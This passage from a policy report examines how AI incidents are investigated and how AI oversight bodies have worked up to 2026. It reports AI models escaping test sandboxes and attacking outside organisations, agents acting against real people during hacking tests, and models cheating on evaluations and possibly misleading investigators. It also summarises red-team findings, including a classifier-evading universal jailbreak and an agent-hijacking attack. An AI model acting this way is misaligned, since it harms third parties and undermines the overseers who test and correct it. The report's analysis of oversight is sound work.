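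OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were outside the researchers' scope. Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who said the researchers did a good job but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. This is a serious gap, because the Kemeny Commission's most important findings were about the people in charge, and it could not have made them if it had been restricted to the behaviour of the valve.

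Wijk and colleagues also had more material than they could read in the time available, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that some of it was deliberately misleading.

### How regulators found out

No American AI law required OpenAI to report the intrusion. In California, developers of frontier AI must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the provision. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that this duty applies only to incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law does not cover the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.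 At a hearing on 10 August, a state official confirmed that the incident "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities anyway.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. He may be right that the bill's wording applied, but no one can test whether its audits would have prevented the intrusion.

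In Europe, OpenAI filed a serious incident report that the AI Act may not have required, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). The European Commission's AI Office, which had gained enforcement powers only on 2 August, sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

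By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Act's exemption for research may prevent them from succeeding, since both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research.

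American states used more general powers. On 3 August, 15 states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. California's attorney general also opened an investigation. Members of Congress had less success with letters. The Office of Representative Casar complained that OpenAI's reply of 31 August was insufficient and omitted the logs he had requested.

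| Investigator | Can it compel evidence? | Who or what limits its scope? | Who controls what it publishes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny commission, 1979 | Yes | The president's order | The commission |
| NTSB | Yes | Federal law | The NTSB |
| METR and Redwood Research | No | Their agreement with OpenAI | The researchers, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Alabama attorney general | Yes | State law | The attorney general, within the law |
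| EU AI Office | Yes, where the AI Act applies | The Act, including its research exemption | The Commission, within the law |

None of the bodies that investigated the 2026 intrusion had both the legal powers of an accident investigator and the technical knowledge to use them. The researchers understood the models but depended on OpenAI's consent. An attorney general can demand documents but looks for breaches of the law, so the company's staff have good reason to say as little as possible.

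### Incidents that stay hidden

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed intrusions by their own models, and outsiders depend heavily on such disclosures. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the attack on its servers but could not tell whose AI system was behind it. A smaller target might not notice an attack at all, and the developer will not find it either without searching its own records.

Disclosures are therefore a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. Meta has since reported incidents of its own, and Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. A developer with no published incidents may have safer models, or it may not have looked for incidents. Unless all developers must report incidents, the most open companies will appear to be the most dangerous.

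### Attempts to create an investigator

METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, The Decoder reports. In September, OpenAI asked for new federal rules, including on incident reporting and independent assessment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). In November, members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

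In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled partly on the National Transportation Safety Board. The board could not compel evidence, and several of its members worked for technology companies. It still produced a highly critical report in 2024 on the Microsoft failures that had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking operation, this one against telephone companies. The department could end the board's work with a memo because Congress had never established the board in law.

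## Peer inspections, scorecards and crisis exercises

Even a well-designed accident board starts work only after something has gone wrong. A government can judge an institution's readiness beforehand by inviting foreign specialists to examine it, scoring it against a checklist, or putting its staff through a simulated crisis. The Fukushima meltdowns and Covid-19 later tested some of the judgements made in these ways.

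### Foreign regulators in Tokyo

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviews national nuclear regulators at their governments' request. Most of the reviewers are senior regulators from other countries, who compare the host's laws and practices with the agency's safety standards. The reviews are meant to help regulators learn from one another. People often call them peer inspections, although the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit". The host government chooses the scope. It can also decide whether to write the standards into national rules, according to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat.

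In June 2007, ten regulators from nine countries spent six days reviewing Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). NISA had already assessed itself and sent its documents, and a smaller team had visited in February to choose the main issues. The reviewers interviewed officials, met industry representatives and watched an inspection at a power plant. They sorted their findings into recommendations, milder suggestions, and good practices for other countries to copy. In their report, they warned against judging a regulator, or comparing countries, by counting the findings.

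The team noticed several weaknesses that mattered four years later, but described them mildly. Japan had no legal rules on accidents worse than those its plants were designed to withstand, because officials considered preventive measures sufficient. Companies prepared for such accidents voluntarily, and the reviewers suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach. They also found the division of duties among Japan's several nuclear bodies unclear, and recommended clarifying it. They observed that Japanese organisations struggled to see why a foreign incident was relevant until something similar happened at home.

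The reviewers were much too generous about NISA's independence. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement like the one the United States had abandoned in 1974. The reviewers noted that the law required the minister to put safety first, and judged NISA "effectively independent". They suggested only that legislation could make this independence clearer. They were also concerned that NISA overruled companies instead of listening to them, and they praised a programme for managing relations with outsiders that included a pocket handbook on building trust between inspectors and plant staff.

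Sixteen days after the mission ended, an earthquake shook the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, which the team had visited. The shaking was stronger than the plant's designers had allowed for, but the reactors shut down safely. In March 2011 a larger earthquake and a tsunami cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. Later investigations blamed the accident on complacency, poor crisis management, outdated standards and collusion between regulators and the industry, according to Claims Journal (2016). The IAEA's own inquiry found that operators had assumed such an accident was "simply unthinkable" and that regulators had not challenged them (Dalton, 2015, *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was ‘Simply Unthinkable’, Says IAEA Fukushima Report*). According to an annex to that inquiry, the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for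 Nuclear Safety*, the 2007 mission had commended Japan for updating its framework after earlier incidents.

A Japanese regulator who assisted a later mission said that the IAEA's 2007 review team had already raised problems with the inspection system and that Japan had never acted on them. No team returned to check before the Fukushima accident in 2011. In its report on the accident that year, the IAEA listed a follow-up review among the safety services.

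The accident led Japan to replace NISA in 2012 with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the industry ministry, and to make preparation for severe accidents compulsory in 2013. A 17-member team reviewed the new authority in January 2016, found it independent and transparent, and urged Japan to change the law to make inspections more flexible, which parliament did in 2017. World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan* reports that a follow-up team in January 2020 saw "considerable headway". So a peer review can help a government that already wants to reform. But one regulator's history can't show how often reviews prevent accidents, and hindsight makes the mild passages from 2007 look more damning than they may have seemed at the time.

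Reviewers also have reasons to be polite. Regulators who review one another expect the roles to be reversed later. The leader of the 2007 team, for example, headed the French regulator, which had hosted the first full review of this kind a year earlier. A government that feels humiliated also doesn't have to invite reviewers again.

### The index that ranked America first

An index uses a questionnaire instead of a visiting team, so its publishers can cover and rank every country. The Global Health Security Index appeared in October 2019, about two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases of Covid-19. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security charity, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. Researchers answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries, using only public information. They combined the answers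 into 34 indicators and six categories, each scored out of 100, and a panel of experts set the weights.

| Category | Weight (per cent) | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 16.3 | 83.1 | 68.3 |
| Early detection and reporting | 19.2 | 98.2 | 87.3 |
| Rapid response | 19.2 | 79.7 | 91.9 |
| Health system | 16.7 | 73.8 | 59.8 |
| International norms | 15.8 | 85.3 | 81.2 |
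| Risk environment | 12.8 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Weighted total | 100 | 83.5 | 77.9 |

The United States came first and the United Kingdom second. The average country scored 40.2, and the publishers warned that no country was fully prepared. In February 2020 President Trump cited the ranking at a press conference as evidence that America was ready. That month, faulty test kits from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were delaying the search for cases, which fell under a category where the country had scored 98.2. By the end of 2021 the United States had recorded about 250 Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 people. New Zealand, 35th in the index, had recorded about one, although being a remote island country made its task easier.

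The ranking's problems came from its questions and how they were combined. Many asked whether a plan, law or laboratory existed, which researchers can check from public documents, but officials may not follow a plan that exists. Averaging also hid weaknesses. The United States came 175th for access to healthcare, but strong results elsewhere in the same category offset this. Different weights would not have fixed the ranking, because a weighted average cannot fall below its lowest component, and for the United States that was 73.8.

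In 2020, Enoch Abbey and colleagues found that the index had not predicted how well OECD countries performed on measures including cases, deaths and testing. Other studies found that countries with higher scores had reported more deaths. Defenders of the index replied that such comparisons were unfair because well-prepared countries count deaths more completely and tend to have older populations.

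These distortions can be large. Suppose the virus infects a tenth of the population in each of two countries, and kills 4 per cent of infected people over 65 and 0.1 per cent of the rest. If 20 per cent of people in the first country and 4 per cent in the second are over 65, the first will have 88 deaths per 100,000 people and the second about 26. If the second country also records only a third of its deaths, its official rate will be about a tenth of the first country's, though both controlled the virus equally well.

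Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, tried to correct for both problems in a 2023 paper in *BMJ Global Health*. They used estimates of excess deaths (those above the normal number) and adjusted for age and national income. After these adjustments, countries with higher scores had lower mortality. But the result disappeared when they used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on officially reported deaths. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* had also adjusted for age, and found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another.

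The defence therefore weakens the claim that preparation was useless or harmful, but it doesn't show that the index works. Any relationship between scores and deaths is so weak that it depends on which estimate of deaths a researcher uses. The publishers revised the questions for the 2021 edition, in which the United States again ranked first.

### Two rehearsals for a pandemic

A simulated crisis can show whether officials are able to use their plans, while an index records only that the plans exist. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day test of the British response to pandemic influenza. The scenario began in the seventh week of an outbreak that was likely to make up to half the population ill and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. Ministers and officials held emergency meetings while local planners worked out how to cope with the demands on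 hospitals, care homes and mortuaries.

The report on the exercise concluded that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. One of its 22 detailed lessons was that social care might be unable to take the patients hospitals needed to discharge. The government kept the report private until October 2020, five months after *The Guardian* published a leaked copy. The researchers who gave Britain the world's highest score for rapid response in 2019 could not have read the report, since they used only public sources.

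Cygnus led officials to draft emergency legislation that later became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. But they had finished implementing fewer than half of the exercise's 22 lessons when Covid-19 arrived, according to evidence heard by the UK's public inquiry. This was partly because the government had moved staff from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. In the spring of 2020, English hospitals discharged thousands of patients to care homes without testing them for the virus.

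The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 and involved 12 states and many federal agencies. In its scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus back from China, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. Participants disagreed about which federal agency was in charge, states did not know how to request equipment, and American factories could not make enough masks and other supplies. A draft report circulated in October 2019, three months before the first American case of Covid-19. That was too little time to build factories, but perhaps enough to decide which agency was in charge.

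Both exercises exposed real faults, many of which reappeared in 2020. They revealed less about problems outside their scenarios. Cygnus began when influenza was already widespread, so nobody practised stopping an outbreak by testing people and tracing their contacts. Crimson Contagion also began weeks after the first American case, so it left out the early search for infections, which went wrong in February 2020. British officials had held a smaller coronavirus exercise, Alice, eight months before Cygnus. Its participants asked for a system to follow the contacts of infected people and for a comparison of quarantine with self-monitoring, but the national plan continued to be based on influenza.

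Scenario writers can only include dangers that they, and the officials who approve their work, are willing to imagine. Japanese regulators who considered a major nuclear accident unthinkable had little reason to rehearse one. Exercises also remove much of the political difficulty of real decisions, such as the anger a minister would face from parents after closing schools. A poor result is therefore stronger evidence than a good one, because officials who cannot cope in a simulation will probably not cope in a real crisis, whereas a good performance may only reflect an easy scenario.

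### The AI scorecards of 2026

At least four scorecards for AI governance appeared in 2026. In April, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rated six governance arrangements. In August, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to score countries' AI policies. In November, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who controls the computers, data and model access that evaluators need. The same month, the Beijing-based World Internet Conference graded the readiness of 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

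| What the framework covers | Who scored it | Agreement between raters | Test against later outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six governance arrangements, on six dimensions | One analyst | Cannot be measured with one rater | None |
| National AI policies, on 25 criteria | Nobody has scored a complete set of policies | A method, but no result | Left to later work |
| Twelve African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises | Three researchers for each project | Consensus after separate coding | None |
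| 24 countries, on 22 indicators | The conference's researchers | No figure in the methods section | None |

Rost took the six dimensions from political theory. Legitimacy means that the people bound by a decision could accept the reasons for it. Accountability means that someone can demand an explanation and impose consequences. Corrigibility means that outsiders can correct or stop an AI system, and non-domination means that affected people can challenge decisions. Subsidiarity places authority at the lowest level that can use it well, and resilience is the ability to keep working under stress. The six arrangements include the IAEA's system for verifying nuclear material, which Rost rated because people often propose it as a model for AI.

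| Dimension | US sentencing algorithms | FDA rules for AI medical devices | EU AI Act | IAEA nuclear safeguards | UK AI Security Institute | Frontier developers' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
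| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Rost drew two tentative patterns from these 36 ratings. First, the obstacles to oversight change in kind as AI systems become more capable. A court can order a company to reveal how its simple sentencing formula works, but disclosure helps less when a model behaves differently during testing or when its developer designs and grades the tests. Second, legitimacy and non-domination suffer more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. Rost's explanation is that people must understand a system to judge or challenge it, whereas a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding it.

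Rost also set out what would refute these patterns. A highly capable system that disclosure could control, or a simple one that games its evaluations, would count against the first pattern. The second would be in doubt if accountability and corrigibility stayed strong for very capable systems, or if legitimacy and non-domination failed first for simple ones. Few scorecards are this explicit, but further ratings could meet all these conditions, and none of the conditions concerns whether well-rated arrangements prevent more harm.

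The ratings also depend heavily on close calls. Rost's appendix lists three as borderline, including the AI Act's "adequate" marks for subsidiarity and resilience. If a second analyst lowered both, the Act would have five weak ratings and the UK institute four, reversing the order the theory predicts for them. Elsewhere Rost concedes that a reviewer could also change the FDA's mark for accountability and the voluntary commitments' mark for corrigibility. The corrigibility mark is hard to reconcile with the UK institute's "failing" mark, because both arrangements ultimately rely on the same companies' willingness to correct themselves. Rost also acknowledges that the most capable systems happen to be under the weakest institutions, so six cases cannot show whether the systems' capability or the institutions' weakness causes the strain.

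A second rater would help to separate Rost's judgement from the evidence. Some agreement would come from chance, because two people who assigned the four levels at random, using each equally often, would match on about nine of the 36 ratings. Prabhakar and colleagues require evaluators to score separately and calculate their agreement, corrected for chance, before they discuss their differences.

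As further safeguards, their framework requires evaluators to fix a list of official documents and a cut-off date before scoring, cite a provision for every score from 1 to 5, and mark an item "not scorable" if they cannot tell whether a provision exists. Prabhakar and colleagues give only a small demonstration, on legal force, in which the EU and South Korean AI laws would get 5 and Singapore's voluntary framework would get 2. They stress that a high score would not show that anyone enforces the policy.

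Their default weights give each of five categories 20 per cent of the total, but the categories contain different numbers of criteria, so individual criteria count unequally. Enforceability is one of six criteria in its category and counts for 3.3 per cent of the total, while privacy and data protection is one of four and counts for 5 per cent. Economic growth counts for 4 per cent, also more than enforceability. The framework advises reading the category results before the total, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

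The World Internet Conference's researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country and used the answers to place it in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. They did not calculate total scores or rank the countries. About two-thirds of the countries reached the top two tiers for setting standards, about 40 per cent for emergency response, and about a quarter for reporting incidents. Like the health index, the assessment used public information. A "no" means that the researchers found no evidence, so a government that is prepared but secretive can get the same grade as one that is unprepared.

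Some of the assessment's rules give odd results. To reach the second tier for incident reporting, a country must have a reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling an actual incident, so a country with no incidents in that period could not qualify. State laws can also count towards a national grade, so California's reporting duty could earn the United States credit even though it did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. The contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, although the assessment covers the actions of companies as well as governments.

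Adan and colleagues used descriptive categories because they thought numbers would look more precise than their documents allowed. For each project, they recorded who designed the evaluation, who controlled the resources, and how freely African participants could work. When Africans designed an evaluation but outsiders controlled the resources, independence was never more than partial. Only a Ugandan study of speech recognition and a South African study of sentiment in social media posts were rated highly independent, and African teams controlled the design and resources of both. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions partly guarantee this pattern, since their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat tests.

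Adan and colleagues' study of joint tests by national AI institutes is more revealing. Kenya progressed from annotating answers in Kiswahili to designing new tasks on fraud and phishing, but no document shows that it ran a model. Canada, a far richer country, was in a similar position, so money alone does not explain who runs the tests. In one exercise, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, whose speakers had little or no control over the scoring tools. That result comes from outside the framework and fits its argument, but Adan and colleagues say their records cannot show that the lack of control caused the errors.

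Testing any of these scorecards against outcomes would be harder than testing the health index, which covered 195 countries and could be compared with an event that reached nearly all of them. With 24 countries, a correlation must be about 0.4 or more to meet the usual standard of statistical significance. Testing all 22 indicators separately would be expected to produce about one significant result by chance. A single event also cannot show whether a scorecard predicts outcomes. Rost had marked voluntary commitments as failing on accountability three months before the Hugging Face intrusion, which no American AI law required OpenAI to report. The intrusion does not confirm that rating, because a year without incidents would also have been consistent with it.

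### Rehearsing an AI emergency

The joint tests by AI institutes examine models, not the officials who would handle an emergency. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held what it described as the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia, talking through how they would respond to an attack involving an AI system. A second exercise followed in San Francisco that September. In January 2025 the agency published a playbook, based partly on the two sessions, that explains what information companies can voluntarily share about such incidents. The playbook does not assess how the participants performed, so outsiders cannot tell which weaknesses the exercises exposed or whether anyone corrected them.

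International exercises are rarer. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it covered had stable arrangements for sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders. The Hugging Face intrusion would make a demanding scenario if participants started at the point before anyone had traced the attack to OpenAI.

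## AI oversight bodies in operation, 2023 to 2026

Three AI oversight bodies now have a record of actual work, whereas exercises and scorecards can only suggest how such bodies would perform. The testing institutes that the UK and the United States set up in 2023 depend on developers' consent, while the European Union's AI Office has had the power to compel developers since 2 August 2026.

| Question | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
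|---|---|---|---|
| What is it part of? | The science department | The Commerce Department | The European Commission |
| Can it demand a model for testing? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it order changes or a withdrawal? | No | No | Yes |
| What resources does it have? | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year | $10 million to $15 million a year | 36 people in its evaluation unit |
| What is its clearest effect on developers? | OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their safeguards | OpenAI repaired two security flaws | Developers answered formal questions |

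### Testing by consent in the UK

According to its website, UK AISI took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024 and had begun testing unreleased models by the end of that period. It has no legal power over developers, so before a release it can test only what they agree to provide.

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with government testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI tested its safeguards against biological misuse from May to August that year. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The institute's staff attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the staff attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent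 OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. In response, OpenAI changed its products, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained its classifiers, which are programs that detect forbidden requests.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. The method encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers did not recognise them. Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw. The report doesn't specify whether the testers were British or American.

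Both companies had an interest in appearing cooperative, but they named specific faults and repairs, which makes their accounts more credible than general praise. The repairs were to safeguards, and neither company mentioned delaying or cancelling a release because of the testers' findings.

The effect of the repairs is less clear. OpenAI points out that the institute had information and settings that real attackers lack, and that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without them. OpenAI's other testing campaigns, which took more than 5,000 hours, might also have found some of the failures. However, the institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end.

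In December 2025 the institute published a report on two years of tests. According to MLex (2025), the institute had tested more than 30 models and could still override the safeguards of every one, but doing so now took its testers 40 times longer. In the UK government's announcement of the report, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the institute's work as a way to find and fix vulnerabilities before people use the systems widely. The increase in time is consistent with that defence, but it could also have occurred because developers improved their safeguards for their own commercial reasons. There was no comparison group of similar developers whose models the institute did not test.

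The institute was slow to publish results for named models. In late 2024 it released two detailed evaluations jointly with its American counterpart, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. Raconteur, a business magazine, probably meant these two when it contrasted the institute's two detailed evaluations with 22 models it had tested anonymously. The institute has named models more often since then. In September 2026, for example, it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

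Its publications also show how uncertain the measurements are. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. It also found that agents appear more capable when testers let them use more computing power, so older tests with tight limits may have understated the danger.

### Changes of mandate and refusals of access

In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Fortune (2025) that the government no longer seemed to regard bias and discrimination as a priority, and that it was unclear who would deal with such harms if the institute did not. A small team may well do better with a narrow task, but a good record on security would not show whether the harms that ministers have set aside are being addressed.

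The institute also had to revise its own methods after a test went wrong in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. Almost all of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute had judged internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Staff noticed the behaviour three days after it began and stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute has since begun adding live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

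A few weeks later, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. By 25 September, there were reports that Anthropic had refused a second time and that OpenAI had made a similar refusal (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

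The reason for the first refusal is unclear. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, but Ticong notes that the company had restricted Mythos 5 similarly and still let the institute test it. Anthropic had also paused some outside hacking tests after the July incident. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies.

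The institute could still test these companies' models after release, but too late to change the safeguards before the public used them. After two and a half years of cooperation, it had no right of access. Developers could withdraw access when testing mattered most, and the institute had no legal means of objecting.

### The American centre

The US government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and has since renamed it twice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), although FedScoop judged its main role more or less the same. Lutnick had said of AI models that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Under its new mandate, the centre must also guard American technologies against burdensome foreign regulation.

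By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still tests models and writes guidance on how to test them, and its work is not limited to machines cleverer than people. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the State Department has ordered its staff to use it in emails, speeches and job titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*).

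CAISI, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gets the models it tests through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the details of the agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

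One finding from 2025 shows the staff's skill, which the number of evaluations does not measure. They discovered two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. At first they thought an attacker could not use the flaws, but they then combined them with a trick that hijacks AI agents. The resulting attack worked about half the time and let them control the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

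IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and $5 million from the first half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer reports that the UK institute has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The two funding ratios are consistent if Transformer's counts the loan, since both then imply a UK budget of $80 million to $90 million.

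IFP, which is campaigning for a larger centre, estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do all the work set out for it in the administration's AI plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. About $32 million of the $84 million is for computing, contractors, overheads and support staff. Even the minimal estimate is well above the current budget. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027.

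The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (TechNews, *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數*, 2026), and the head of NIST has filled in since.

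Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. In August, members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News. The centre has continued to publish some work. NIST's list of the centre's updates includes items on two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August. In October, the American company Scale published a chemistry benchmark through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The centre also asks for comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

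So the instruction may have applied mainly to American models. All the evaluations of named models that NIST has listed since the centre was first renamed appear to be of Chinese models. The public can read about weaknesses in foreign rivals' products but not in those of companies that have agreements with the centre.

### The order and the export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the centre had little influence on the decision. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the sequence. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department forced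 the withdrawal using export controls, which normally restrict the supply of sensitive goods and knowledge to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

According to Transformer, Fall was reportedly briefed on the technical abilities of Anthropic's model, and the centre seems to have tested the model a few days before the withdrawal. But Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence. The outcome came from a contest among the president's chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, a former White House AI adviser, several business leaders and others. Nobody in the government or the companies was legally required to listen to the centre.

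The episode shows that the US government can act against a frontier model within days. It is unclear whether the action was justified, because the government published neither the test results nor the standard that the models had failed. The episode also makes the framework less voluntary in practice, because a developer that refuses to cooperate now knows that the department housing the centre can take its product off the market. Lawfare therefore describes the result as a de facto licensing system. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

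The administration responded with a plan to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the president's science and cyber advisers, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters argue that the change could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress its findings to suit the technology industry.

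Both sides can draw on the British experience. Transformer attributes some of the UK institute's influence to its links with the centre of government. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable mention several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. That comparison may be unfair to CAISI, whose findings could be classified. The UK institute had access to the prime minister and also published regularly, so outsiders could check some of its advice against its results. In the United States, publication was already restricted when officials moved closer to the president.

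### The EU AI Office's first months

The AI Office has legal powers that the other two bodies lack. It can demand documents, require access to a model and evaluate it, order a company to correct a problem, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the office can also fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

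These powers enforce EU rules for general-purpose models that took effect a year earlier, in August 2025. During that year no one could enforce the rules, and the Office could only encourage companies to comply. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, describes the Office's approach in that period as very cooperative. The delay did give companies time to prepare documents and appoint representatives.

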